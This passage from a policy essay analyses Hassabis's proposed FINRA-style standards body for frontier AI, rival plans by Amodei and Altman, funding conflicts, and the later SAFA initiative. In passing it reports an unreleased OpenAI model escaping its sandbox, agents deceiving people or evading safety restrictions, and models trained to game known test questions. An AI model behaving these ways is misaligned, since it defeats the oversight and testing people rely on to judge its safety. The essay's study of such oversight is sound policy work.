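He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and those that deal with the public generally have to belong to it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation, although the government can overrule it.

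The AI industry would provide most of the standards body's funding. Hassabis argued that the body would need a lot of money to hire first-rate technical experts and pay for the computing power to run large tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. He told Axios that independent members should form a majority and that he wanted them to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

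The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that met certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether others could download it. Models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the same level. The body would update the benchmarks regularly, because a level that only the best models reach today may be ordinary a year later.

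At first, frontier labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was involved. It would also check whether agents tried to deceive people or get around their safety restrictions. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, the government could require models to pass them before deployment in the United States.

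Hassabis suggested revising the tests perhaps every three months. Labs would help write the early versions, but the body would eventually develop secret tests of its own. Otherwise a lab could train a model to do well on known questions without making it safer.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis did not say what evidence would justify a slowdown, who would decide on it or how long it would last. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) connected his proposal with "Plan A", a blueprint by influential researchers for delaying superintelligence through international coordination. Hassabis asked for much less, since he treated a slowdown as an emergency measure.

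The reviews' length and timing limit what they could achieve. Hassabis wrote that the period would be "up to 30 days", which sets a maximum and no minimum, although Kahn described it as at least 30 days. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a month may be too short for some important questions. The review also begins only when a lab wants to release a model. The OpenAI model that got out of its sandbox was unreleased, and a lab could use a powerful model to speed up its own research for months without submitting it for review.

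If the benchmarks measure general ability, a small model built only for biology might fall below the threshold even though it could help someone design a dangerous virus. The body could add a separate threshold for each danger, but it would then have to examine more models from universities and start-ups, which Hassabis wanted to leave alone.

### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI published their own plans within a few weeks of Hassabis's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted American leadership and outside testing of the most powerful models. They disagreed mainly about who should have the final say.

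| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | FINRA | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Who would regulate | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | A federal agency | A US-led international forum |
| Main power | Voluntary reviews, perhaps mandatory later | Blocking a model's release from the first day | Certifying countries and companies, and limiting access to models and markets |

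Amodei's plan would change the labs' incentives soonest, because his agency could stop a dangerous release immediately. Similarly, the FAA must certify new aircraft designs before airlines can carry passengers in them. But a government agency can depend too much on the industry it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would face the same problem, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs.

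Altman's plan deals most directly with rivals abroad. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't secretly diverting material to weapons. It relies on governments to let inspectors in, and North Korea has expelled them. Altman would give countries a reason to cooperate by making access to frontier models and markets depend on certification. This incentive works only while the United States has something other countries can't easily get elsewhere, and Kimi K3 suggests that the American lead is small.

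Another American proposal would give the companies much less influence. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for government agencies to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are, as they already do with nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. Each level would require stronger safeguards than the one below. Examiners would work inside the labs, so they could find problems during development instead of just before release. This would close the largest gap in Hassabis's plan, but the government would have to recruit many experts quickly.

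In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) warns that the president could control any federal AI regulator. Gadinis notes that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss a regulator who blocked a favoured company's model, or order one to block a critic's.

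Gadinis proposes that independent experts write the standards and accredited auditors check that labs follow them, as in accounting. The international body that writes accounting standards began in 1973 under the profession's control. In 2001 it became independent of the industry that paid for it, with full-time members who had given up their jobs at firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. But Gadinis's account shows that government pressure was essential, because the body reformed only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. AI labs would need similar pressure to give up control of a standards body.

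### Who pays the inspectors

Most critics of Hassabis's plan object to its funding. An organisation that depends on the labs for money may hesitate to anger them, and FINRA's record gives this fear some support. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules.

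Bennett's complaint is consistent with the payoff tables. Suppose a lab would earn an extra $500 million by rushing a model out, and the standards body would catch it one time in four and fine it $100 million. The expected fine is $25 million, so rushing is still profitable. These figures are invented, but any fine that is small relative to what a large company gains by rushing has the same effect.

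FINRA has also been slow to use its powers. It can label a brokerage firm "restricted" if the firm has a particularly bad record. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year. SLCG's clients often sue brokers, so it has its own reasons to criticise FINRA, but its count is based on public records that others can check.

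Hassabis's plan partly addresses the problem of weak fines. In its mandatory form, a model that failed could not enter the American market, and losing those sales would hurt a company far more than a typical fine. That penalty is strong enough, but its size also makes it harder to use, because an official who delays a product worth billions will face intense pressure from the company, its investors and possibly the White House.

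An independent majority on the board would also help, but FINRA already has one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn that the interests of supposedly public members can shift over time. They compare industry-funded AI testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. Many products with excellent ratings then collapsed.

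They would separate the people who define safety from the people the industry pays. Neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, and the labs would pay for shared testing equipment. This seems better than Hassabis's arrangement because a lab could still provide the expensive computers without influencing what counts as a pass. But it would need a reliable neutral funder, and the easiest one to find is a government, which may want influence of its own.

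Smaller companies worry about a different conflict of interest. A large lab already has the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated review, while a start-up would have to hire them. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the biggest companies writing them.

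Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would protect most small companies at first. It would help a company less when it was about to catch up, because its costs would rise just as it began to threaten the leaders. Giving such companies seats on the board and basing fees on revenue would reduce this problem.

### How long the scheme stays voluntary

According to Kahn, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio understood why Hassabis wanted to begin with voluntary reviews but criticised the plan for relying on them. Bengio said a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system was essential, and he wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

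There is a good argument for a trial period. Nobody yet knows how to measure many of the dangers reliably, and a bad test could block a safe model or pass a dangerous one. Practising on models from willing labs would let the body find such errors before its decisions have legal force.

A voluntary scheme can also have more effect than the first payoff table suggests. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would bring a lab prestige by showing that its models mattered. Customers might also refuse to buy untested models. The threat of government action could have a stronger effect. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. A lab might gladly accept a 30-day review if it expected the review to prevent a longer, less predictable delay.

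These incentives are weakest near AGI, when the stakes are highest. A lab that believed it was weeks away would probably care little about prestige, and it might think that the government would never dare stop it. Hassabis wrote that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests had been shown to work, but he set no date and did not explain who would judge whether they worked. Congress could keep the trial period and meet Bengio's objection by passing a law that made the reviews mandatory after, say, 18 months unless it decided otherwise.

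### Models outside the scheme

Even a mandatory scheme would miss models that nobody intends to sell in the United States. Kahn points out that a country could build a powerful AI system purely for its armed forces or government. Losing access to American customers would not matter to such a country, but an accident with the system could still harm people everywhere.

Hassabis hoped that an American body would lead to shared international standards. Kahn gives this hope some support, noting that regulators in many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But the owner of a military AI system, unlike a drug maker, has no reason to ask a foreign regulator for approval. Regulating such systems would take a treaty and a way to check that countries obeyed it, such as monitoring the large data centres needed for training, and Hassabis's essay includes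 neither.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. The body would have access to unreleased models from every frontier lab, so foreign spies would make it one of their main targets. Some of its findings might also be secret. If it discovered that a model could attack power grids, publishing the details would help attackers as well as warn operators.

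By October Hassabis was putting more emphasis on international standards. In Dublin he called for an international body to set standards for developing and using AI safely, Aristegui Noticias reported. He did not explain how it would relate to the American body he had proposed in July.

### Rules that can keep up

Hassabis also said in Dublin that AI certification should be proportionate to the risks and adapt quickly as the technology develops, so that it does not hold back innovation. His earlier point was that a two-year-old rule would probably address the wrong thing, and someone who accepts it might conclude that having the wrong regulation is worse than having none.

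That is sometimes true. A rule that made labs spend their testing time on offensive language, for example, could leave them less time to test for cyberattack risks. Hospitals and banks could also trust an untrustworthy model because it had a certificate based on an outdated test. In both cases the public would be worse off than if everyone knew the model had not been checked.

But having no rules is also harmful, because it leaves in place the incentives that make labs rush. Many useful rules also don't require predicting the next danger. Gadinis notes that since January California has required the largest labs to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. A duty to report incidents works equally well whether an agent has attacked a website or done something nobody has thought of yet. Hassabis's argument is therefore strong against writing particular technical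 tests into law, but weak against basic duties such as reporting incidents, admitting inspectors and protecting models from theft.

A flexible regulator also needs more discretion than one that applies fixed rules, and the labs would be its main source of information about new dangers. The faster it has to change its tests, the more it will depend on the labs. Independent staff and funding are therefore even more important for it than for FINRA.

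### What happened to the plan

The July proposal received unusually broad support. Kahn reports that Altman called it "thoughtful" and that Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Even Sacks, who generally opposed regulating technology, saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government control.

The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal. Officials wanted to replace improvised decisions like the June order against Anthropic with a more predictable system. The administration later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled, according to The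 Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting, 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and from Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved. Hassabis had instead wanted the United States to set up the body first and the labs to then submit models to it.

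On 12 September Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes", and Gadinis quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

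Later that month the plan became more definite. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies intended to launch the organisation, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would still be modelled partly on FINRA, but without government oversight.

| | Hassabis's plan in July | SAFA as reported in September |
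|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Yes | None |
| Testing models itself | Yes | Undecided |
| Power over releases | Voluntary at first, mandatory later | Enforcement powers not announced |
| Scope | Every frontier-class model | Meta and many open-source developers probably left out of the first round |

SAFA would write common rules for pre-release tests and for how labs disclose safety incidents, and decide which independent auditors are qualified. 李 reports that the founders disagreed about whether SAFA should also run tests, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some. They had discussed several well-known people as possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

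The loss of government supervision matters more than the other changes. FINRA can discipline brokers because its authority is backed by federal law and the SEC. SAFA could expel a lab that broke its rules, but the lab could keep selling its models. An agreement among competitors to delay their products might also break antitrust law, and the companies would have less protection if no government agency had approved it. SAFA could still be useful, because trained auditors and common rules for reporting incidents would give a future regulator something to build on. But on its own, SAFA is close to the voluntary scheme that leaves the payoffs unchanged.

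In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would apply before release, so they would cover the internal models that Hassabis's reviews would miss. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

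The response from Trump's circle was hostile. In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Sacks had been willing in July to consider an industry-run body, so he seems to object mainly to giving such rules the force of law. Unfortunately, without legal force, a lab could ignore the rules.

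Hassabis continued to argue for government involvement. On 1 December he publicly backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called AI regulation and governance "very important", according to 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

The standards body Hassabis wanted by the end of 2026 does not appear to exist. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not announced the launch of SAFA by early December, and even if they open it on schedule, it will lack the federal supervision he proposed. An American lab that rushed out a model in December risked an improvised order from the federal government, as Anthropic had found in June, but did not have to pass a standing federal safety test.
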